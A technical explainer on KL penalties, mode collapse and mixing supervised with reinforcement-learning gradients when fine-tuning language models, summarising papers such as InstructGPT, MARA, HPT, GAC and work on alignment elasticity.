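The formula for the next-token term assumes that the text consists of answers to the same prompts that the reward covers. This assumption doesn't hold in InstructGPT, where the pretraining mix and the reward covered different text.

A model with unlimited capacity could satisfy both terms at once, following the KL optimum on customers' prompts and reproducing the corpus exactly on documents. Any positive mixing weight $\lambda$ would then give the same policy. The two contexts overlap a little, because web text contains some questions with answers, but too little to explain why Ouyang and colleagues had to raise the weight to about 20 to recover the lost abilities.

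The trade-off arises in a real model because the same parameters produce both kinds of text, so reward updates also disturb how the model continues documents. The mixing weight determines how quickly the next-token gradient repairs that damage relative to how quickly reward updates cause it.

Developers also stop training long before equilibrium. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, an advantage of one point in reward would multiply the odds of an answer by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, at equilibrium. A run of a few hundred thousand sampled answers is unlikely to come close to that. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that developers rarely train models to convergence, so a policy usually remains close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty. The formulas indicate the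 direction of training, and what happens if someone trains for much longer or with a much smaller coefficient.

### The KL optimum as Bayesian conditioning

The KL optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Suppose the good output has prior probability 0.1 and the bad one 0.9, and a judge would label the good output "good" with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1. If the judge labels an output "good", the products are $0.1\times0.9$ for the good output and $0.9\times0.1$ for the bad one. These are equal, so each output now has probability 0.5.

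Reinforcement learning reaches the same answer if the reward is $\log p(\text{good}\mid y)$ and $\beta = 1$, because exponentiating the reward recovers the judge's probability. With $\beta = 0.5$ that probability is squared, so the products become $0.1\times0.81$ and $0.9\times0.01$, and the good output gets 0.9. Halving $\beta$ is therefore equivalent to conditioning on "good" verdicts from two independent judges, and $\beta = 0.1$ is equivalent to conditioning on ten. If there is really only one reward model, its verdict is counted repeatedly, mistakes included, and the policy becomes far more confident than the evidence justifies.

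In this special case, conditional training aims for the same ideal policy, though by a very different method. A model trained on labelled text and given the "good" token should reproduce $p(y\mid\text{good})$.

An identity connects the objective to this target. Writing $\pi^*$ for the KL optimum,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\beta\big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

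Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the left side is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. This is variational inference, which approximates a posterior distribution by searching for the nearest one a model can represent. Korbak and colleagues argue that this view explains the KL penalty better than reinforcement learning does, because it gives the penalty a purpose other than restraining the policy. It also separates choosing a target from finding a policy that matches it. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models.

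A developer can choose the target first and derive the reward from it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this for a target made of two bell curves. The reward is positive for outputs that the reference produces less often than the target and negative for those it produces more often. With this reward, the KL optimum is exactly the target.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. He proves that as $\beta$ shrinks, the KL optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on validity, which he calls the filtered model. One could sample from it by sampling from the reference model and discarding every invalid answer. Of all the policies that always give valid answers, the filtered model is closest to the reference in reverse KL.

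### Should a policy remain a conditional of the original model?

Korbak's argument drew replies from other researchers, who disagreed about whether collapse is always bad.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thought that developers should often want a policy with no randomness. He argued that if a model has beliefs about which answer is best, it should give that answer. Variety matters when someone draws several samples, but he would build it into the reward by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the previous ones failed. A person who wants ten different suggestions has no reason to want ten samples that resemble web text. He thought the KL penalty was useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

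Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, considered it very important that the trained policy be some conditional of the original model, because people may never be able to give good feedback on a task as complex as telling the truth. If the feedback is bad, optimising it harder makes the model worse, and staying close to existing data limits the damage. He was also thinking of a model that predicts the world, where the KL penalty lets a developer interpret the feedback as picking out one part of what the model already knows.

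Jacob Hilton, a co-author of InstructGPT, doubted that the choice mattered much for models of the time. He said that when training changes a policy only slightly, any reasonable method that raises the reward and controls the amount of change can be made to work. A well-tuned PPO run could omit the KL term, because PPO's limit on each update already controls how fast the policy changes.

Much of this depends on what the model is for. An agent acting on a user's behalf should usually take the best action every time, whereas a model meant to represent what people write must preserve the variety in their writing. Christiano's position also assumes that someone can write down the full reward, and Hubinger's assumes that the KL penalty produces a conditional of the original model's distribution. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on both assumptions.

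Nicolicioiu and colleagues provide some support for rewarding variety directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to find routes through graphs with several valid routes, some short and some long. When trained with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty, the model used relatively few kinds of route. Adding a bonus for each route that differed from the others in its group increased the variety significantly. The bonus was easy to define because the routes had labels, but there is no equally simple test of whether two essays or proofs differ in substance.

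### Why policies collapse despite the penalty

The KL optimum and the optimum with the next-token term both keep the reference's proportions among outputs with equal rewards. If the reference gives one correct proof a probability of 0.099 and another 0.001, both optima preserve the ratio of 99 to 1. When the coefficient is small, nearly all the probability goes to correct proofs, so a user sees the first proof about 99 times out of 100.

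GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider this a defect of the target itself. They show that in KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the choice of penalty also changes the target, so the usual rule of thumb fails that reverse KL settles on one mode, or cluster of good outputs, while forward KL covers them all. When the penalty is weak and correct answers have equal rewards, both directions tend to specify a concentrated distribution, so even a perfect optimiser would produce the collapse that researchers often blame on poor optimisation.

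Their remedy, MARA, rescales the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. In the example with two proofs, raising the rarer proof's reward by $\beta\log 99$ would make the two equally likely under the KL formula. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved variety and performance in language models and models that generate molecules. It worked with either direction of KL, while both directions failed without it.

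Dymetman would judge the 99-to-1 policy differently because he treats the filtered model as the ideal. The disagreement is about whether the reference's preference among correct answers is worth keeping. It probably is if the rare proof is uncommon because it is awkward to read, but a chemist looking for new molecules has little use for a preference learned from the training data.

The route to the optimum can concentrate a policy further. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a policy that picks one of several outcomes and follows the reward gradient exactly. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$,

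$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j.$$

Suppose two correct outcomes have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and all other outcomes are wrong. Both have an advantage of 0.7, but the more common one gets a push of 0.14 and the other only 0.07, so the gap between them widens. Small initial preferences could have grown the same way in the "Paris" experiment, even though a wide range of sentences earned the same reward. The effect weakens late in training because the advantages shrink as the policy becomes correct almost every time.

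Sinha and colleagues cancel the effect by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group of samples, which makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. In their test on a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region despite a bonus for randomness. The corrected version found all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Making probability proportional to reward is also questionable when mediocre outputs earn partial credit, since an answer that earns half credit would keep half the probability of a fully correct one.

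Another cause, which Dymetman identifies, is that a real model may be unable to represent the target. He built an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first token when the middle one is different.

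The reference model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on one of them. The restricted policy can reliably repeat one token, but it can't cover all nine valid sequences without also producing invalid ones. As $\beta$ falls, even a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman found that at small $\beta$ even a policy that could represent the target collapsed, because the steep reward gradient at the start of training pushed it away from that target.

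This is a problem for Hubinger's position, because a policy trained with a weak penalty may be far from any natural conditional of the original model. The example is tiny, and a large language model can represent much more than a table that remembers one token. But Dymetman cites work showing that even simple checks on an output can define a target that no standard language model matches exactly.

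*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studied a more drastic failure, in which accuracy itself falls abruptly after a long period of improvement. Huang, Xu and Li saw this in two model families, Qwen and Phi, under five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that updates strengthen or weaken together, and argue that training concentrates on one strategy until the model can no longer solve varied problems.

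They prove that no fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty prevents this if the best strategy's reward lead is large enough compared with $\beta$. Under the KL formula, a strategy that starts at 0.1 against a single rival at 0.9 reaches 99% once its lead exceeds $6.8\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.01$ a lead of 0.07 is enough. In their experiments, an index of concentration rose before accuracy fell, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out another cause of both. Their own method, which prompts the model with several solution methods and balances progress among them, outperformed the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points.

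### Forward KL and its costs

Forward KL penalizes omissions heavily, so fitting the policy to the filtered model this way can preserve variety that weak reverse KL penalties lose. But a policy that can't represent the target still has to give up either coverage or accuracy. In Dymetman's example, the best policy by forward KL stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only about 39% of its outputs were valid, barely up from 35% at the start.

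Minimising the forward KL also requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls this intractable, and for a general reward it usually is. With a right-or-wrong reward, one can sample the reference model and keep the correct answers, which takes about ten attempts per correct answer if the model is right 10% of the time. Next-token training on those answers minimises the forward KL. The method fails on problems that the reference model almost never solves. *FERPO* (2026) instead draws actions from the policy that collected the data and weights them by how much more likely they are under the target than under that policy.

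Experiments on reasoning provide little evidence that forward KL is generally better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random.

*CRISP* (2026) reports a much worse result from self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of itself, here to shorten its reasoning. With reverse KL, Qwen3-8B scored 95.7% on MATH-500 and 75.0% on AIME 2024, two sets of mathematics problems. With forward KL, it scored 5.7% and 0.4%, and its answers grew to the 30,000-token limit. The teacher was a copy of the student refreshed every 50 steps, so errors could feed back into later training. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to a next-token loss on a fixed corpus, but it shows that broad coverage doesn't guarantee stability.

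Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, point out that GRPO's estimator of reverse KL gives the right value on average but has the gradient of forward KL. Training follows the gradient, so a GRPO run with this penalty may behave more like a run with a next-token loss on the reference model's outputs. Results from "GRPO with a KL penalty" are therefore uncertain evidence about the reverse KL optimum.

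*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty that compares the policy with the reference only on correct answers, leaving the policy free to reduce the share of wrong ones. On several mathematics datasets, this conditional KL penalty gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength and preserved variety among correct answers. It suits someone who regards the filtered model as the ideal, but it would preserve the 99-to-1 split between the two proofs.

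### Choosing the coefficient in practice

The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how good the reference model already is. Dymetman calculates that for the KL optimum to be right 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A reference that is already right 90% of the time needs no reward. He suggests that developers choose the accuracy they want, estimate the reference model's accuracy from samples, and calculate $\beta$ from the two.

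Ziegler and colleagues, who in 2019 were the first to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, chose a target KL distance instead and let a controller adjust $\beta$. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives their rule. Let $K$ be the measured KL and $K^*$ the target. After each step, the controller computes the relative error $e=(K-K^*)/K^*$, clips $e$ to $[-0.2, 0.2]$, and multiplies $\beta$ by $1+0.1e$.

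If the measured KL is 50% above the target, the clip limits the error to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. A hundred such steps would multiply $\beta$ by about seven. When the KL is too low, $\beta$ falls and the policy can move further from the reference. Runs with different random seeds end at about the same distance from the reference, which makes them easier to compare.

The target still has to suit the task. In the two-output example, a policy that always gives the good output has a KL of $\log 10$, or 2.3. A controller with a target of 3 would keep lowering $\beta$ towards zero without ever reaching it.

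Most developers now use a small fixed coefficient for the KL penalty, or none. According to Lambert, open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, has a default of 0.05, but its public run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used zero. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero.

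One reason for the change is that checkable rewards are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Another is that long tasks have created a more urgent problem, because an agent may take more than 20 turns and the software that generates its text can compute slightly different token probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability grew beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore discard tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. This controls how far the policy moves between sampling and updating, much as Hilton described, but like PPO's clip it doesn't limit how far the policy moves over the whole of training. With $\beta = 0$, the equilibrium is the one for reward alone, so the model's outputs stay varied only because training starts from a varied model and stops before reaching that equilibrium.

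Zhang and Ba take a middle course by penalising distance from a running average of the policy's own past parameters. A moving reference doesn't fix an end point. If a developer trained to the KL optimum, made it the new reference and repeated this $n$ times, the result would be $p(y)e^{nr(y)/\beta}$ divided by a constant. In the worked example, five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ raise the probability of the good output from 0.1 to 0.9996, the same as one round at $\beta = 0.1$. Together with a better estimate of the KL gradient, the moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. The model also solved more problems when sampled repeatedly, so the extra freedom didn't reduce its variety at that scale.

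### Drift back towards pretraining

An equilibrium lasts only while training continues to apply the signals that produced it. After reinforcement learning ends, a developer or customer may fine-tune the model on other data, and no reward will maintain what the model learned.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that aligned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when fine-tuned further. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, the tendency of models to return faster the more alignment training has changed them. In their experiments, further fine-tuning degraded aligned behaviour rapidly at first, then much more slowly once the model was near its pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained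 on more data.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two of the comparisons behind this. Training an aligned model back towards its earlier behaviour consistently produced a lower loss than training in the aligned direction. Models trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, since good prediction and good compression are equivalent. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller new one. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, each at a rate inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, performance on the alignment data declines about a thousand times as fast as performance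 on the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The larger dataset corresponds to the stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force.

The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data, so the pretraining corpus has no direct influence during that stage, and any tendency to return to pretrained behavior must come from the parameters. The experiments are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the theorem is. Part of the effect may arise because on-policy reinforcement learning tends to keep the model near its starting point, so it has only a short distance to return. That wouldn't explain why the models with more alignment training returned faster.

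A developer who expects further fine-tuning can apply the same two restraints again, using the aligned model as the reference for the KL penalty and including alignment examples in the next-token mix. The choice of new data also matters, since *Continual Safety Alignment* associates the reversion mostly with examples that produce large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the text it is learning.

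## Mixing supervised and reinforcement gradients in reasoning training

InstructGPT's pretraining mix protected abilities that the reward didn't measure. Developers of reasoning models also add a next-token loss, but they do it because some problems are too hard for the model to solve by sampling. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight answers, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong, and then GRPO gets no gradient from them.

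A worked solution written by a person or a stronger model gives a gradient even if the model being trained could not have found it. But the solution may contain steps that the model would almost never write. Training on those steps pulls the model away from its own distribution, which *RL's Razor* links to forgetting. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) report an example with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*. SFT on worked solutions raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 19.3 to 44.5, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 28.3 to 25.3. GRPO raised the mathematics average almost as much, to 43.1, and raised the GPQA score to 36.4.

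### One gradient with four factors

Lv and colleagues write the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning in a single form:

$$g=\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\cdot\hat A\cdot\nabla\pi_\theta.$$

- The likelihood gradient $\nabla\pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that makes a piece of text more probable. It is the same in every method.
- The advantage $\hat A$ determines whether the text becomes more or less probable, and by how much.
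- The denominator $\pi_{\text{den}}$ is a probability that rescales the update. Lv and colleagues call it the reference policy, but it is usually not the frozen model used in a KL penalty.
- The stabilisation mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that the algorithm skips, such as those that PPO clips.

| Method | Source of the text | Denominator | Advantage | Mask |
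|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | worked solutions | current policy | always 1 | none |
| REINFORCE | policy's own samples | current policy | +1 or −1 | none |
| GRPO | policy's own samples | policy that wrote the batch | reward relative to the group | clip |
| LUFFY, on worked solutions | a stronger model | 1 | reward relative to the group | none |

LUFFY, a method from 2025, adds a fixed proportion of worked solutions to each batch and scores them alongside the model's own answers.

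The denominator strongly affects what the model learns from a worked solution. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of a token's probability $\pi$ with respect to its own score is $\pi(1-\pi)$. SFT divides this by $\pi$, so the push on the score is $1-\pi$, which is 0.99 for a token with probability 1% and 0.5 for a token with probability 50%. With a denominator of 1, the pushes are 0.0099 and 0.25. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, which helps the model learn unfamiliar steps and helps explain why SFT changes the model so much. LUFFY applies an extra reweighting factor because, with a denominator of 1 alone, such tokens would have almost no effect on training.

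Lv and colleagues derive the single form from an objective that combines the expected reward with a penalty on the forward KL from the worked solutions. This objective is the previous section's next-token mix with worked solutions as the data. Since $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, the reward part of its gradient equals $\sum_y r(y)\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. One can estimate this sum with samples from any policy that covers the same outputs by dividing each term by that policy's probability of $y$, which gives the single form its denominator.

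They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict". The algebra shows only that one training loop can compute both gradients. On a given batch, the two gradients may still point in opposite directions. If their relative weight is fixed, training settles on a compromise wherever the worked solutions differ from the highest-reward answers.

### Switching one question at a time

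Lv and colleagues' own method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), chooses one loss for each question instead of mixing the two with a fixed weight. The model writes eight answers to the question, and a program counts the correct ones. If the count is above a threshold $\gamma$, the training code computes the reinforcement learning loss on those answers. Otherwise, it computes the next-token loss on the worked solution. The overall mix therefore depends on how many questions the model is failing. In training, the share of next-token updates started high and declined to a small but nonzero level. The decline came later for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than for a 7-billion-parameter one.

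With $\gamma=0$, the setting for the Qwen models, the worked solution is used only when all eight answers fail.

| Training | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other subjects | Qwen 1.5B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 58.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 | – | – |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
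| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

The mathematics columns average six benchmarks, and "other subjects" averages GPQA and ARC-c, a set of reasoning questions. HPT has the best average in every column, though SFT alone scored slightly higher on AIME 2025 (22.8 against 21.9). The Llama comparison is less reliable because Lv and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the LUFFY paper. All the training was on mathematics, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

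Raising the threshold to one or two correct answers out of eight sent more questions to SFT, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average fell from 41.9 to 38.7 and 39.0, respectively. One likely reason is that reinforcing a correct answer the model found itself changes the model less than imitating someone else's. For the weaker Llama model, Lv and colleagues used a threshold of two, so the best setting probably depends on how much the model can already do.

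Replacing SFT inside HPT with LUFFY's treatment of worked solutions lowered the average to 38.1. When all of a model's own attempts at a problem fail, it may need the strong push that SFT gives to unlikely tokens.

HPT also had the highest overall chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, and GRPO did worse on this measure than the methods that included SFT. This suggests that the worked solutions taught the model approaches that reinforcement learning alone had not found.

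### Choosing the weight from the noise

A switch based on accuracy doesn't account for how reliable each gradient is. *GAC* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous weight for the whole batch, chosen so that the mixture of the two noisy gradients is as close as possible, on average, to the mixture one would want without noise.

Let $\mu$ be the weight on the SFT gradient and $1-\mu$ the weight on the reinforcement learning gradient. Three quantities describe the gradients:

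- $\sigma_s^2$ is the noise in the SFT gradient, meaning its expected squared distance from its true value.
- $\sigma_r^2$ is the same for the reinforcement learning gradient.
- $\Delta^2$ is the disagreement, the squared distance between the two true gradients.

The developer also specifies $\alpha$, the weight that SFT would have in the absence of noise. If the two noises average zero and are independent, the expected squared error of the mixed gradient is

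$$E(\mu)=(\mu-\alpha)^2\Delta^2+\mu^2\sigma_s^2+(1-\mu)^2\sigma_r^2.$$

The first term is the cost of departing from the intended mixture, and the others are the noise that each gradient contributes. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu^*=\frac{\alpha\Delta^2+\sigma_r^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.3$, $\Delta^2=2$, $\sigma_s^2=1$ and $\sigma_r^2=3$. Then $\mu^*=(0.6+3)/6=0.6$, twice the intended weight, because the reinforcement learning gradient is noisy. The expected error is 1.02, compared with 1.56 at $\mu=0.3$. If $\sigma_r^2$ falls to 0.5, $\mu^*$ falls to 0.31. If $\sigma_r^2$ stays at 3 but the disagreement $\Delta^2$ rises to 20, $\mu^*$ is 0.375, because departing from the intended mixture now adds more error.

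The formula does not determine how much supervision is desirable, because $\alpha$ already reflects that choice. GAC raises $\alpha$ when the policy's KL from the reference model exceeds a target and lowers it when the KL is too small.

Measuring the gradients' noise exactly at every step would take too much computation, so Hu and colleagues use substitutes that the training code can compute quickly. They use the variance of the loss across worked solutions for $\sigma_s^2$, after discarding the highest and lowest 10%. They compare the multipliers that the two losses apply to each token for $\Delta^2$, and use the variance of the normalised advantages for $\sigma_r^2$. At 50 checkpoints, the correlations between these substitutes and the true quantities were between 0.76 and 0.84.

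The substitute for $\sigma_r^2$ may fail on the hardest questions. Under GRPO's usual normalisation, a group's advantages have a variance of 1 if some answers are right and some wrong, and 0 if all are right or all are wrong, so the substitute equals the share of questions with mixed results. When the model fails every question, the substitute drops to zero and the formula moves weight away from the worked solutions, which is the opposite of HPT's rule. GAC's preset schedule favours SFT early in training, when the model is most likely to fail every question.

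Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 worked math solutions and 20,000 math prompts for reinforcement learning. Every method had the same token budget. The scores are averages over three runs on AMC, a set of competition problems.

| Method | AMC score |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 52.1 |
| SFT alone | 55.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Fixed weight of 0.58 | 62.1 |
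| CHORD (scheduled weight) | 62.5 |
| Weight set from the KL alone | 62.8 |
| HPT | 63.4 |
| GAC | 65.8 |
| GAC with token weighting | 67.2 |

Token weighting, which comes from the earlier method CHORD, multiplies the SFT loss on each token by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This reduces the effect of tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1. Even without token weighting, GAC scored 3.7 points above the fixed weight. With the fixed weight, two of the three runs suddenly lost variety around step 300, and accuracy dropped by 4.2 points. GAC increased the SFT weight from 0.52 to 0.67 in response to the same rise in noise, and its runs did not collapse.

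The formula's share of the gain is harder to determine. Hu and colleagues average each new estimate with the previous weight, blend the result equally with a preset schedule, and limit each change to 0.01. As written, their equations and default settings would make the weight settle at about 99% of the schedule's value plus 1% of the formula's. Yet replacing the schedule with a constant 0.1 or 0.9 lowered the score by less than half a point, so the code probably keeps a separate average of the estimates. A run with token weighting and no schedule scored 66.1, which is better evidence that the formula is useful.

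GAC also beat HPT by about two to three points on tests of code, science and logic. On AMC, it led by 2.2 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.8 with 7 billion parameters and 3.3 with 14 billion, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that gains grow with model size. Hu and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, and every reward came from checking an answer. They make no claim about learned reward models, whose errors may be systematic, which would violate the formula's assumption that noise averages to zero.

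### Why a separate second stage can work

GAC's SFT weight fell from about 0.85 to between 0.15 and 0.20 during training, and HPT made a similar transition. Both methods shift gradually from SFT to reinforcement learning, and in their developers' tests both outperformed the usual approach of finishing SFT before starting reinforcement learning. But *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a second stage succeeds because it no longer trains on the original data.

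The task is parity, which means computing the product of a string of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. A short training example gives only the string and its product. A long example also gives the running product after each value, so each step requires multiplying just two numbers. Researchers believe neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity in a single step, but networks can learn it quickly from the long examples.

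Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on data in which a fraction $p$ of the examples were long. They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. With 50 values and $p=0.25$, accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of random guessing, even after about ten million examples. But the model had learned the long method. When they sampled from it instead, it wrote a long, correct answer 25% of the time, matching the share of long examples in the data, and guessed the rest of the time.

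Greedy decoding fails here because of how the answers begin. Every long answer starts with the first input value, and by chance so do half of the short ones. Once the model has written that value, the probability that the answer continues is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

At $p=0.25$ the probability of continuing is 40%, so the model stops after one token and is right half the time. Continuing is more likely than stopping only when $p$ exceeds one third, and the transformers' accuracy rose sharply at about that point.

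Reinforcement learning raises the proportion of long answers. Long answers are nearly always right and short ones are right half the time, so keeping only correct answers doubles the odds of a long one. If 25% of answers are long at the start, one round of training on the correct answers raises that share to 40%, which is enough for greedy decoding to succeed. If only 1% are long, it takes six rounds. This also explains why answers grew longer during training, even though the reward did not depend on length.

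Tsilivis and colleagues proved two theorems about a simpler model of linear predictors. The first shows that next-token training produces a model that writes long answers at the same rate as the data and fails under greedy decoding when $p$ is below one third. The second covers further training with STaR, which applies the next-token loss to the model's own correct answers. The number of rounds needed grows only with $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, and the total number of training steps is polynomial in $d$ unless long examples are exponentially rare.

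The training before reinforcement learning still matters. When the switch to reinforcement learning came too early, the transformers sometimes wrote longer answers without becoming accurate. In a second task, multiplying two seven-digit numbers, 10% of the examples included the working. The model didn't learn this longer method from them in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning couldn't strengthen it.

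Tsilivis and colleagues compared reinforcement learning after next-token training with next-token training alone, so their results don't show that strict sequence beats mixing. Their update rule does allow a rough calculation. Suppose 10% of the original examples are long, and each round trains on an equal mix of original examples and the model's own correct answers. The long share then settles where

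$$p=0.5\times0.1+0.5\times\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which gives $p=0.25$. This is below one third, so greedy decoding would never succeed. If only a quarter of the mix is original data, the share settles at 57% and it does. A supervised term can therefore hold a model back when most of its examples skip the reasoning. HPT and GAC used worked solutions, which don't have this problem.

The theorems cover only linear models on an artificial task, but similar patterns appeared in language models. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, keeping the reasoning in only 5% of the examples. The model's accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning, and GRPO quickly closed the gap. The model then kept improving, with answers unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The parity mechanism doesn't explain this later improvement, which probably drew on the model's pretraining.

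### When the second stage undoes the first

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue against running SFT and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) strictly one after the other. DPO trains on pairs of answers, increasing the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. It needs neither a reward model nor new samples.

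They measured a model by a weighted sum of its DPO and SFT losses, and proved that on some datasets, training with DPO and then SFT leaves this sum a constant distance above its minimum. This holds for any positive weights, however long the two stages last. The SFT stage's objective doesn't include the DPO loss, so more training only brings the model closer to the optimum for SFT alone.

Computing both losses at every step would avoid this but takes much more memory. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less memory. ALRIGHT chooses one loss at random for each step, using DPO with probability $\lambda$, so the average gradient equals that of the weighted sum. MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is from its best value, multiplies each distance by that loss's weight, and trains on the loss with the larger result. With equal weights, if DPO is 0.3 above its best value and SFT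 is 0.5 above, the next step uses SFT. On Llama-3-8B, these methods outscored sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and raised the win rate on preference data by up to 31%.

The theorem is less relevant to reasoning training than its general form suggests. It covers training that ends with SFT, as when a customer fine-tunes an aligned model, whereas reasoning models usually finish with reinforcement learning. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so it lacks the protection against forgetting that on-policy data seems to give. A high SFT loss at the end of training may not matter either, if the worked solutions were only a means of getting the model to solve problems.

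Joint training is one of several remedies for forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also lists averaging a model's parameters from before and after a training stage, but this did not work in its tests.

### Anchoring with earlier correct answers

The supervised text can also come from the model itself. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) address a problem that appears later in training, when the reward on training questions keeps rising but accuracy on new questions falls. They saw this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. Because the rewards came from checking answers, the researchers attribute the decline to solution patterns that worked on the training questions but didn't generalise.

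A KL penalty did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues resumed training from the best checkpoint and used that checkpoint as the reference model. Coefficients up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while a coefficient of 1 prevented it but stopped the model from improving. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which suggests that the policy was still no longer producing some kinds of solution that the reference model produced.

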